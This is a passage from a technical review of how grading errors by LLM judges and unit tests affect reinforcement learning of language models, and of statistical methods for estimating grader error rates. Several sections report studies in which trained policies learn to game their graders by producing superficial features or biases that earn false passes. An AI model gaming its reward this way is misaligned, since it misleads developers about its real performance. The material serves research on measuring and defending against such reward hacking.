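| Apparent TPR (true value 0.95) | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The apparent TNR falls from 0.78 to 0.52 as the pass rate rises from 50 to 95 percent, even though neither the grader nor the experts have changed. At 95 percent, 1,000 pairs contain 950 true passes and 50 true fails. The experts wrongly fail about 28 of the true passes and correctly fail about 48 of the true fails. More than a third of the responses they fail are therefore good, and the grader correctly passes nearly all of these, but each one is counted as a false pass.

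J has the same problem, falling from 0.71 to 0.47, so it is independent of the pass rate only when the labels are perfect. Zhou and colleagues also found that TNR fell sharply and TPR rose slightly when stronger models wrote the answers. A developer therefore can't tell from this pattern alone whether failures have become harder to catch or expert mistakes make up more of the recorded fails.

The error rate could plausibly be higher than 3 percent. Peng and colleagues' two groups of labellers disagreed on nearly 10 percent of pairs. If their errors were independent and equally common, each group had an error rate of about 5 percent. At that rate, the running grader's apparent TNR would fall from 0.76 to about 0.42, almost as far as in the example where the grader actually missed more failures.

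If the experts' error rate $e$ is known, and their errors are unrelated to the grader's, a correction recovers the true value:

$$\mathrm{TNR} = \frac{\text{share both fail} - e \times \text{share the grader fails}}{\text{share the expert fails} - e}$$

At a 95 percent pass rate, the three shares are 4.0, 8.75 and 7.7 percent, and with $e$ = 0.03 the formula returns 0.80. But the result is very sensitive to $e$. If $e$ is assumed to be 2 percent, the formula returns 0.68, and at 4 percent it returns 0.99.

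Rechecking the disputed pairs is more dependable. In the same 1,000 pairs, the grader passes about 37 that the experts fail, and around 27 of these are expert mistakes. If a careful panel corrects them, the estimate of TNR rises from 0.52 to 0.81. At a pass rate of 50 percent, the developer would have to recheck about 111 such pairs to find 14 mistakes, and correcting them would barely change the estimate.

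Random errors in the reference labels are unlikely to explain the changes in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, because the pass rates there stayed below 50 percent. Even if the reference panel mislabelled 10 percent of pairs at random, the running grader's apparent TNR would fall by only about three percentage points as the pass rate rose from 25 to 43 percent.

It probably explains a pattern in Yazdani and colleagues' figures. They had GPT-5.5 judge each response three times on each criterion and used the majority verdict as the reference. The table shows their results for three policies on science prompts. The pass rates are approximate and derived from other figures they report.

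| Policy | Pass rate by majority verdict | Stray passes, where the majority failed | Stray fails, where the majority passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 0.90% | 1.89% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56% | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 73% | 2.57% | 0.95% |

Per 1,000 verdicts, the grader gave about 6 stray passes and 6 stray fails to the Llama model, and about 7 of each to Qwen3.5-4B. It seems to become more lenient as the pass rate rises because borderline cases split evenly between passes and fails for every policy, and a similar number of stray verdicts makes up a larger share of whichever class is smaller. These rates measure only the grader's consistency, since a mistake that GPT-5.5 makes all three times counts as correct.

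Errors that the reference shares with the grader have the opposite effect and can hide a real decline. When the running grader's TNR is 0.40, it catches 20 of 50 true fails and passes 30. If the reference also passes 20 of those 30, it records only 30 failures, and the apparent TNR is 0.67. This is a particular risk when the reference is another language model, and Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that, with model-based labels, they can't rule out shared biases as the policy's responses change. Rechecking disagreements wouldn't find these 20 errors, because the grader and the reference agree on them. Experts would have to check responses that both passed.

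## Which grading errors change what the policy learns

Two graders with the same Youden's J can make very different mistakes, and the policy may not learn equally well from both. If the mistakes are random, J and the pass rate together predict most of their effect on training. But if the policy can learn to trigger the mistakes, they can become common during training even if they were rare at the start.

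### How J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random grading errors affect GRPO. Take a single prompt with one pass/fail reward, and suppose that a share π of the policy's responses are good. The average reward is then the grader's own pass rate, $q$, and the standard deviation of the reward is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

A good response earns TPR on average and a bad one earns the false-pass rate, FPR, so their expected advantages under GRPO are

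$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-q}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-\pi)J}{\sigma}, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{\pi J}{\sigma}$$

The average for good responses minus the average for bad ones is J/σ. For the running grader, this gap is 1.52 at a 50 percent pass rate, where good responses average +0.76 and bad ones −0.76. At a 95 percent pass rate, the gap grows to 2.65, but good responses average only +0.13 and bad ones −2.52.

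The gap determines how the share of bad responses, $b = 1-\pi$, changes over training time $t$. In the simplest case, with one kind of good response and one kind of bad,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,[b(1-b)]^2$$

where η is the learning rate. One factor of $b(1-b)$ arises because the policy learns only from groups that contain both good and bad responses. The other converts a change in the odds of a bad response into a change in its probability.

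Every factor on the right side except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, bad responses die out. If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, bad responses take over. The policy must produce some good responses at the start, since training can't reinforce responses it never samples.

Learning speed depends on more than J. Rad and colleagues say that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed, which holds exactly for Dr. GRPO because it doesn't divide by σ. With GRPO, a perfect grader's gap is $1/\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$, and the ratio of the noisy gap to this one is phi, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the expert's. With J fixed at 0.75, a policy trained with the grader in the running example therefore learns at 76 percent of the speed it would with a perfect grader when the pass rate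 is 50 percent, and at 32 percent when the pass rate is 99 percent.

### Why false fails slow the last improvements

False fails cause the late slowdown. When nearly every response is good, a grader with no false fails gives nearly every response the same reward, so σ shrinks towards 0. Dividing by a small σ enlarges the penalty for the few bad responses, and their share falls as 1/t². If the grader wrongly fails even a small fraction of good responses, σ can't shrink below $\sqrt{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}$, which is 0.22 for the running grader. The share of bad responses then falls only as 1/t. Cutting that share to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as much training under 1/t² and ten times as much under 1/t.

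The table applies the equation to three graders that all have a J of 0.75. Each entry is the training time needed, as a multiple of the training time needed with a perfect grader.

| Stage of training | No false fails (TPR 1, TNR 0.75) | Running grader (TPR 0.95, TNR 0.80) | Strict grader (TPR 0.80, TNR 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate from 50% to 95% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| From 95% to 99% | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
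| From 99% to 99.9% | 1.2 | 6.2 | 11 |
| Beyond 99%, with groups of eight | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on group size. The derivation uses the standard deviation over all the responses the policy might produce, but GRPO uses the standard deviation within a small group. A lone failure among eight responses gets an advantage of −2.65 no matter how rare failures become, so the signal stops growing even with a perfect grader. False fails still do harm with groups of eight, but bad responses decline as 1/t with or without them. The difference between the graders should be larger with the groups of 64 in *DeepSeekMath*.

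### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, in groups of eight, for 1,410 steps. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, which the researchers flipped at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the policy solved on the first attempt.

| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Problems solved |
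|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changes at J = 0, as predicted. The two runs at J = 0.3 are harder to interpret. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes do more damage than false fails, and link this to their late-stage result. But that result favours the grader with no false fails, and the policy trained with that grader did worse.

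The gap formula gives a better explanation, because these policies were far from the late stage. At a pass rate of 12.8 percent, J/σ is 1.56 for the grader that makes only false fails and 0.68 for the one that makes only false passes. Groups of eight reduce the first grader's advantage to about 25 percent, because it often fails every response in a group. Above a pass rate of 50 percent the order reverses, and at 95 percent J/σ is 0.66 for the grader with only false fails and 2.47 for the one with only false passes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that false passes do more harm throughout training, although Gupta and Joshi cite it as evidence that they do more harm at equal J. The measured difference is also small, about eight of the 594 problems.

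Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found even more tolerance of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, rewarding the share of three unit tests that each program passed. They reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of 16 programs. Over two fixed checkpoints late in training, the average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 with correct rewards, 0.884 with 20 percent of groups reversed, 0.870 with 30 percent and 0.806 with 40 percent. The confidence interval for the model trained with 20 percent of groups reversed includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

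However, reversing whole groups does less harm than flipping the same share of verdicts separately. When the researchers flipped 10 percent of verdicts separately for each program, the best score was 0.85 to 0.86, compared with about 0.89 when they reversed 10 percent of whole groups. J is 0.80 in both cases. For a single pass/fail reward, reversing 10 percent of groups leaves the average advantage at 80 percent of its correct value, whatever the pass rate. Separate flips leave it at 80 percent when half the responses pass but only 50 percent when 95 percent do, because most of the fail verdicts are then on good responses. The same rate of separate flips can therefore do more harm later in training, when the pass rate is higher.

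Tolerance of grading errors also depends on the model. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for whole mathematics questions. By Gupta and Joshi's account, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent with 40 percent of questions reversed, close to the 75.9 percent it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent reversed, although J was 0.40, at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

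Some Qwen results should carry little weight as tests of a grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same kind of test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. If a model improves without information from the reward, its improvement under a noisy grader can't show that the grader was good enough.

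The theory also predicts that noise affects how fast the policy improves but not its final performance. Rad and colleagues stopped after two passes through the data, before their curves could meet, and leave the final outcome open. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with injected grading errors and found that the accuracy gap persisted even with substantially more computation. The extra computation went into sampling more responses per prompt, so a much longer run might still close the gap.

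Even in theory, J affects the endpoint if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. The policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a lower J leaves more bad responses at that point. A developer with a fixed budget also has to accept whatever the policy has learned when the budget runs out.

### False passes that the policy can learn to produce

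All of this assumes that the grader is equally likely to pass any bad response. Suppose instead that the running grader always passes responses with some irrelevant feature. At first, one response in 100 has the feature, and all of these responses are bad. At a 50 percent pass rate, this lowers J only from 0.75 to 0.73. But responses with the feature get an average reward of 1.00, compared with 0.58 for the rest, so training makes the feature more common. If it spreads to every bad response, the false-pass rate reaches 1 and J falls to −0.05.

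*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this difference with a policy trained on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors delayed learning but didn't significantly affect the final result. False fails triggered by an answer's format also only delayed learning, because the policy stopped using that format and then received correct rewards.

Systematic false passes were more harmful. When the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, its false-pass rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the reward, and the policy stopped improving. The policy didn't get worse, because an approximate answer still requires most of the calculation.

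Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any response with a particular superficial feature, the damage depended on the feature. With correct rewards, the policy solved 85.6 percent of problems. One feature reduced that to 0.6 percent and another to 64.3 percent. The policy didn't exploit a feature that earned a false pass only half the time. The damage tracked how often the feature initially appeared multiplied by how much advantage it gave, which an average false-pass rate doesn't measure.

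Switching to a trusted checker at intervals helped, but the policy kept producing the feature. Using it every tenth step was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

A rising pass rate weakens the incentive to exploit such an error. For the running grader, a response certain to pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which falls from 0.86 at a 50 percent pass rate to 0.31 at 95 percent. The risk is therefore greatest early in training and on prompts where the policy still usually fails.

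Not every repeated false pass spreads, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, with the main hypotheses and tests fixed before the data existed. Two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model trained on the same 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. One copy was rewarded for passing the tasks' original unit tests, about three per task. The other had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

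The original tests accept the same wrong programs every time, so their errors don't average out as random flips do. These errors inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet when Zhang scored the two policies on new tasks with the larger test sets, they finished 0.20 points apart. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the preregistered margin of 1.5. False passes made up the same share of rewards throughout training.

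Zhang then checked all 2,821 rewarded false passes and confirmed real bugs in 48 percent of them. Many of the others came from faults in the larger test sets. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and the audit found no sign of deliberate cheating. A wrong program that passes one task's tests is usually no use on another task, which may be why the policy didn't learn a general way to earn false passes. The experiment covers small models and short runs, so it can't rule out such learning at a larger scale.

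### Whether to favour precision or J

In an early version of their paper, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye advised developers to prefer moderate accuracy with high precision, the share of pass verdicts that are right. They based this on their comparison of two language-model graders. Both graders passed more than 90 percent of correct programs, but the smaller one had lower precision. The policy trained with the smaller grader peaked at 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the larger grader and 0.900 for correct rewards. Rad and colleagues instead advise developers to measure J early, and Gupta and Joshi list the disagreement as unresolved.

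Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye withdrew their general preference for precision in the revised version of their paper, because each grader had only one training run and judged only its own policy's programs. They had also trained policies with 25 combinations of false-pass and false-fail rates, but they flipped all the passes in a group together, or all the fails, so they couldn't separate the effects of the two errors. Swapping the two error rates under this kind of noise leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged, apart from a penalty for badly formatted answers.

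Before training, precision correctly ranks Rad and colleagues' two graders with a J of 0.3, which J can't distinguish. The grader that makes only false fails has a precision of 100 percent, and the one that makes only false passes has a precision of 17 percent. But as the pass rate rises, high precision becomes easy to achieve and stops identifying the better grader. At a pass rate of 95 percent, the two graders have a precision of 100 and 96 percent. Precision still ranks the one with only false fails higher, although that grader's gap between good and bad responses is now about a quarter of the other's. A grader that passes everything also has a precision of 95 percent, even though the policy learns nothing from it.

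Precision also leaves out the fail verdicts, which cause most of the problems late in training. J includes them, but it stays at 0.75 while the policy learns more and more slowly from the running example's grader than it would from a perfect one. For random errors, the most useful metric is phi at the policy's current pass rate, which requires TPR, TNR and the pass rate.

Choosing among these metrics does not address errors the policy can trigger. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that an error's structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that its rate determines how much harm it does within each of those outcomes. A rare superficial feature ruined one policy, while widespread errors in Zhang's tests were harmless, which supports their conclusion. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, most tasks were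 mathematical, and several central results depend on a single run or a single pairing of policy and grader.

Their proposed reporting standard follows from this conclusion. Researchers should report both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, test the effects of the two errors separately, and probe language-model graders with responses designed to fool them. They should also plot a trusted reward beside the training reward. The standard allows them to report J with a confidence interval instead of the two rates, but readers then couldn't calculate phi. Measurements at the start and end would reveal a false-pass rate that had climbed to nearly 1 by step 50, but only after the rest of the run was wasted. The plot of the trusted reward could reveal the problem in time to stop the run.

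### From one verdict to a whole rubric

Most of these experiments used a single pass/fail reward, but the gap formula extends to rubrics. If criterion $j$ has a share $w_j$ of the total weight and its own Youden's index $J_j$, meeting it raises a response's expected reward by $w_j J_j$. The expected advantage from meeting it is therefore

$$\frac{w_j J_j}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the whole reward. This assumes that meeting one criterion doesn't change the chance of passing the others. The sign of J then matters for each criterion separately. If the grader misreads one criterion so badly that its J is negative, training pushes the policy to violate that criterion, even if the J pooled over the whole rubric is high.

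Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that fits this account, in which reversing the meaning of rubrics cut a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving criteria out reduced it only gradually. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's reward resembles a short rubric because it averages three unit tests, so the tolerance they found suggests that rubric training can survive moderate random error.

A rubric grader's errors are probably not random, though. A grader that accepts a vague mention in place of a specific instruction may do so on thousands of prompts, so the policy can benefit from one habit on all of them. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a requirement, and a policy could learn to elicit this kind of mistake. Such errors are more like the superficial features in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* than like wrong programs that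 pass only one task's tests. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers deliberately added eight biases to language-model graders, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

A high pass rate offers less protection against grading errors when a rubric has many criteria than when there is a single reward. A policy that meets 95 percent of the criteria may still fail a few of them most of the time, and false passes on those few can raise its reward the most. An average over the whole rubric would barely reflect these false passes, so developers need error rates for the criteria that the policy still fails.

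A rubric may also omit something important, which no comparison of verdicts on its criteria can detect. A grader could match the experts on every criterion, with a J of 1, and still train the policy to write worse answers. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts, even when the stronger grader was used in training.

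## Measuring error rates when expert-labelled failures are rare

Experts can measure TNR only on responses that truly fail, and late in training the policy produces few of them. If experts label 400 random response–criterion pairs at a 95 percent pass rate, about 20 will be true fails. If the grader catches 16 of those, the estimated TNR is 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.92. The interval for TPR, estimated from the other 380 pairs, is 0.92 to 0.97, so nearly all the uncertainty in J comes from TNR.

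At a 50 percent pass rate, the same 400 labels would include about 200 true fails, and the interval would be 0.74 to 0.85. Finding 200 true fails takes about 4,000 labels at a 95 percent pass rate and 20,000 at 99 percent. At the pace of Peng and colleagues' labellers, 4,000 labels would take roughly 800 person-hours.

These are Wilson intervals, which contain every true rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on small samples. If the grader caught all 20 fails, the textbook interval would have no width, while Wilson's would run from 0.84 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which textbook 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time, even with 100 items. It recommends Wilson intervals or simple Bayesian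 ones, and the Bayesian ones also give 0.58 to 0.92 here.

### Sampling by the grader's verdict

Developers could try to find more failures by having experts label more of the pairs that the grader failed. At a 95 percent pass rate, 46 percent of the running grader's fail verdicts are true fails, compared with 1.1 percent of its pass verdicts. But TNR also depends on the failures that the grader missed, which are all among its pass verdicts.

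Suppose the grader has judged 10,000 pairs, failing 875 and passing 9,125, and experts label 200 from each group. They find about 91 true fails among the fail verdicts and 2 among the pass verdicts. Simply dividing 91 by 93 would give a TNR of 0.98. The correct calculation uses inverse-probability weights, which count each labelled pair as the number of pairs it represents. That number is 875/200 = 4.4 for a fail verdict and 9,125/200 = 45.6 for a pass verdict:

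$$\mathrm{TNR} \approx \frac{4.4 \times 91}{4.4 \times 91 + 45.6 \times 2} = 0.81$$

This estimate depends heavily on the two missed failures. It would be 0.90 with one missed failure and 0.74 with three. There is an 11 percent chance that the experts find no missed failures, in which case the grader would appear perfect.

The equal split measures TNR less precisely than 400 random labels do (standard error 0.11 instead of 0.09), because a random sample contains 365 pass verdicts instead of 200. Even the best split, about 40 fail verdicts and 360 pass verdicts, would save only a tenth of the labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026) found a similar loss of precision when they grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and estimated its accuracy from 200 labels. Labelling the same number of answers from each group gave a typical error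 of 4.56 percentage points, compared with 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to group size.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for evidence and want to know what share of the relevant ones they found. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain no relevant ones, which makes the search look perfect and rewards people for checking less. In the cases Webber examined, using about 80 percent of the labels on unretrieved documents gave a confidence interval close to the narrowest possible.

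Sampling by verdict is much better for measuring false fails, which are common among fail verdicts. The equal split cuts the standard error of TPR from 1.1 to 0.3 points.

### When experts review only the fail verdicts

Late in training, a developer may send only the fail verdicts to experts, since that is an efficient way to find good responses that the grader wrongly failed. Those labels can't be used to calculate the grader's error rates. The grader failed every response in the sample, so it appears to catch every true fail (a TNR of 1) and wrongly fail every true pass (a TPR of 0).

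Adding a few pass verdicts to the expert review doesn't solve this unless the developer also weights them. If experts review all 875 fail verdicts and 2 percent of the pass verdicts, they see 400 failures that the grader caught and about 2 that it missed. Without weighting, the TNR is 0.995 and the TPR is 0.28. Counting each reviewed pass verdict 50 times returns the two rates to 0.80 and 0.95.

Medical researchers call this verification bias, because a test's result affects whether anyone verifies it. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent.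 After weighting to account for patients who had no biopsy, the figure is 57 percent. It would be 77 percent if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, and 87 percent if they had found one, so a single patient can change the result by ten points.

The weights also depend on how experts chose the cases. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (2025) describes the usual situation, in which the decision to verify a case depends on its test result. If experts picked suspicious-looking pass verdicts, each missed failure they found would represent fewer than 50 pairs, and the weighted TNR would be too low. Developers should therefore choose the pairs at random within each group and record the sampling rate.

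### Other ways to find failures

A second grader can narrow the search for false passes. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first grader but makes unrelated mistakes. Of the 9,125 pairs that the first grader passed, the second fails 531, including 80 of the 100 false passes. Experts would then find a true fail in 15 percent of those 531 pairs, compared with 1.1 percent of all 9,125.

If the two graders shared many mistakes, though, the second might catch only 30 of the 100 false passes. If experts ignored the pairs that both graders passed, the estimated TNR would be 0.93. Experts therefore need to label some of those pairs too, even though they will find few failures there.

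Developers can also make failures by damaging good responses, for instance by deleting the advice on urgent care. Jarmak recommends matched cases that differ by one material violation. This can easily supply hundreds of failures, but only of kinds the developer thought of. If the policy's remaining failures are mostly subtle, as they may be once it has improved, a test made of obvious omissions could give a TNR of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.40. Damaged responses are more useful for checking whether the policy's new style makes a particular omission harder for the grader to detect, which developers can do by deleting the same advice from early and late responses.

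Older checkpoints have plenty of natural failures, which experts may already have labelled, but the grader may catch the current policy's failures at a different rate. Similarly, Collot and colleagues point out that adding extra examples of a rare class makes the test set less like the responses developers want to measure. Old failures and damaged responses can reveal weaknesses in a grader, but estimating its current TNR requires a random sample of the current policy's responses.

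### Criteria from the same response

The intervals above assume that all pairs are independent, but pairs from the same response usually aren't. For example, an answer about fever that stops halfway may fail four criteria, and its confident tone may lead the grader to pass all four. If 20 true fails come from five such responses and the grader's mistakes within a response have a correlation of 0.5, the 20 fails contain about as much information as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent fails. The interval around a TNR of 0.80 would then be roughly 0.46 to 0.95.

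Responses to the same prompt also share a rubric, so one ambiguous criterion can mislead the grader on all of them. Developers can account for both kinds of dependence by resampling whole prompts. They draw as many prompts as they started with, allowing repeats, and recalculate TNR using all the labels attached to each prompt drawn. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results gives the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses the same method, resampling 82 scientific papers 10,000 times instead of treating the pairs of review comments from each paper as independent.

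But resampling can't add failures that the experts never found. If none of the labelled failures is a false pass, TNR is 1 in every resample. Cronin and Vickers found that when few missed cases turned up, resampled 95 percent intervals for a corrected measure of accuracy contained the true value only 77 percent of the time. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own success rate had the right coverage at small sample sizes. A developer with few labelled failures should use such a model, treating each prompt as a group.

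### Correcting a measured pass rate

Developers also use error rates to estimate the policy's true pass rate from the grader's verdicts. The formula given earlier, π = (q − FPR)/J, is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the authors of a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model graders and give a confidence interval based on the variance

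$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\mathrm{TNR}(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{m_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of verdicts, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled true passes and true fails. With 10,000 verdicts from the running grader and 400 random labels at a 95 percent pass rate, the standard error is 1.6 points. About 80 percent of the variance comes from TPR, because the correction applies the error in TPR to nearly all the pairs. A shortage of failures therefore affects this estimate much less than it affects the estimate of TNR.

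The expert pass rate calculated directly from the same 400 labels would have a standard error of only 1.1 points, so the correction makes the estimate worse. By Choi and colleagues' formula, the running grader reduces the number of labels needed by about a third at a 50 percent pass rate but nearly doubles it at 95 percent. These figures are the best case, because the formula leaves out the effort of searching for failures. Choi and colleagues also ran experiments with multiple-choice questions, in which only 6 of 56 pairings of a model and a grader saved labels. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders saved labels on a benchmark of human preferences, although the correction reduced bias.

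The estimate becomes unstable as J shrinks because the formula divides by J. A one-point error in the grader's pass rate becomes a 1.3-point error in the estimate at a J of 0.75 and a 10-point error at 0.10. Errors in TPR and TNR grow in the same way and can push the estimate above 100 percent or below zero. At a 99 percent pass rate, the running grader passes 94.25 percent of pairs. If a small sample put its TPR at 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected pass rate would be 101.7 percent. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the error rates for a set of film recommendations came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

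Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the pass rate changes, provided the error rates stay the same. The error rates may well change between checkpoints. If the running grader's TNR has fallen to 0.40 by the time the pass rate reaches 95 percent, correcting with the old TNR of 0.80 gives an estimated pass rate of 97.7 percent, which leaves out more than half of the failures.

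Borrowed error rates can reverse a comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, using one set of error rates for both. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the corrected estimate put it 33 points behind, with an interval for the difference entirely below zero. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

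Fiedler had better results with PPI++, a method that needs labels for the model under study. It starts with the expert pass rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it according to whether the grader's pass rate is higher or lower overall than in that sample. As J approaches 0, the adjustment disappears and the estimate depends only on the expert labels. In the running example, PPI++ would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, slightly lower than with the labels alone.

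### A labelling plan for two checkpoints

Suppose a developer wants to know whether TNR changed between an early checkpoint with a 50 percent pass rate and a late one with 95 percent, and can collect 2,100 expert judgments. Each checkpoint responds once to the same 1,000 prompts, and the first grader marks every response on ten criteria, which gives 10,000 pairs per checkpoint. A second grader then marks the late-checkpoint pairs that the first one passed. Experts label a random sample from each group without seeing either grader's verdict. The last two columns assume that both graders have the running grader's error rates and make unrelated mistakes.

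| Group | Pairs | Labels | Weight | True fails found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, all pairs | 10,000 | 600 | 16.7 | 300 |
| Late, first grader fails | 875 | 200 | 4.4 | 91 |
| Late, only second grader fails | 531 | 400 | 1.3 | 60 |
| Late, both graders pass | 8,594 | 800 | 10.7 | 2 |

The late checkpoint gets 1,400 of the 2,000 labels because failures are harder to find there. Its TNR is the weighted number of true fails in the second row divided by the weighted number of true fails in all three late rows. Each failure in the last row changes the estimate by less than two points, so finding one by chance affects the estimate much less than it did with a weight of 45.6.

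The developer saves the other 100 judgments to recheck the late pairs that the first grader passed and an expert failed. If experts wrongly fail 3 percent of good pairs, they will report about 24 false failures in the last row alone, compared with two real ones.

With independent pairs, the estimated change in TNR has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared with 12 points for 1,000 random labels at each checkpoint. If the second grader caught only 40 percent of the first one's false passes, the margin would be about 10 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, because experts also sample the pairs that both graders passed.

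The developer allows for dependence by resampling the 1,000 prompts, keeping each prompt's labels from both checkpoints together and recalculating the weights each time. This will probably widen the margin somewhat. A fall in TNR from 0.80 to 0.40 would still be unmistakable, but a fall to 0.75 could easily be due to chance. Even with independent pairs, narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 4,600 labels.
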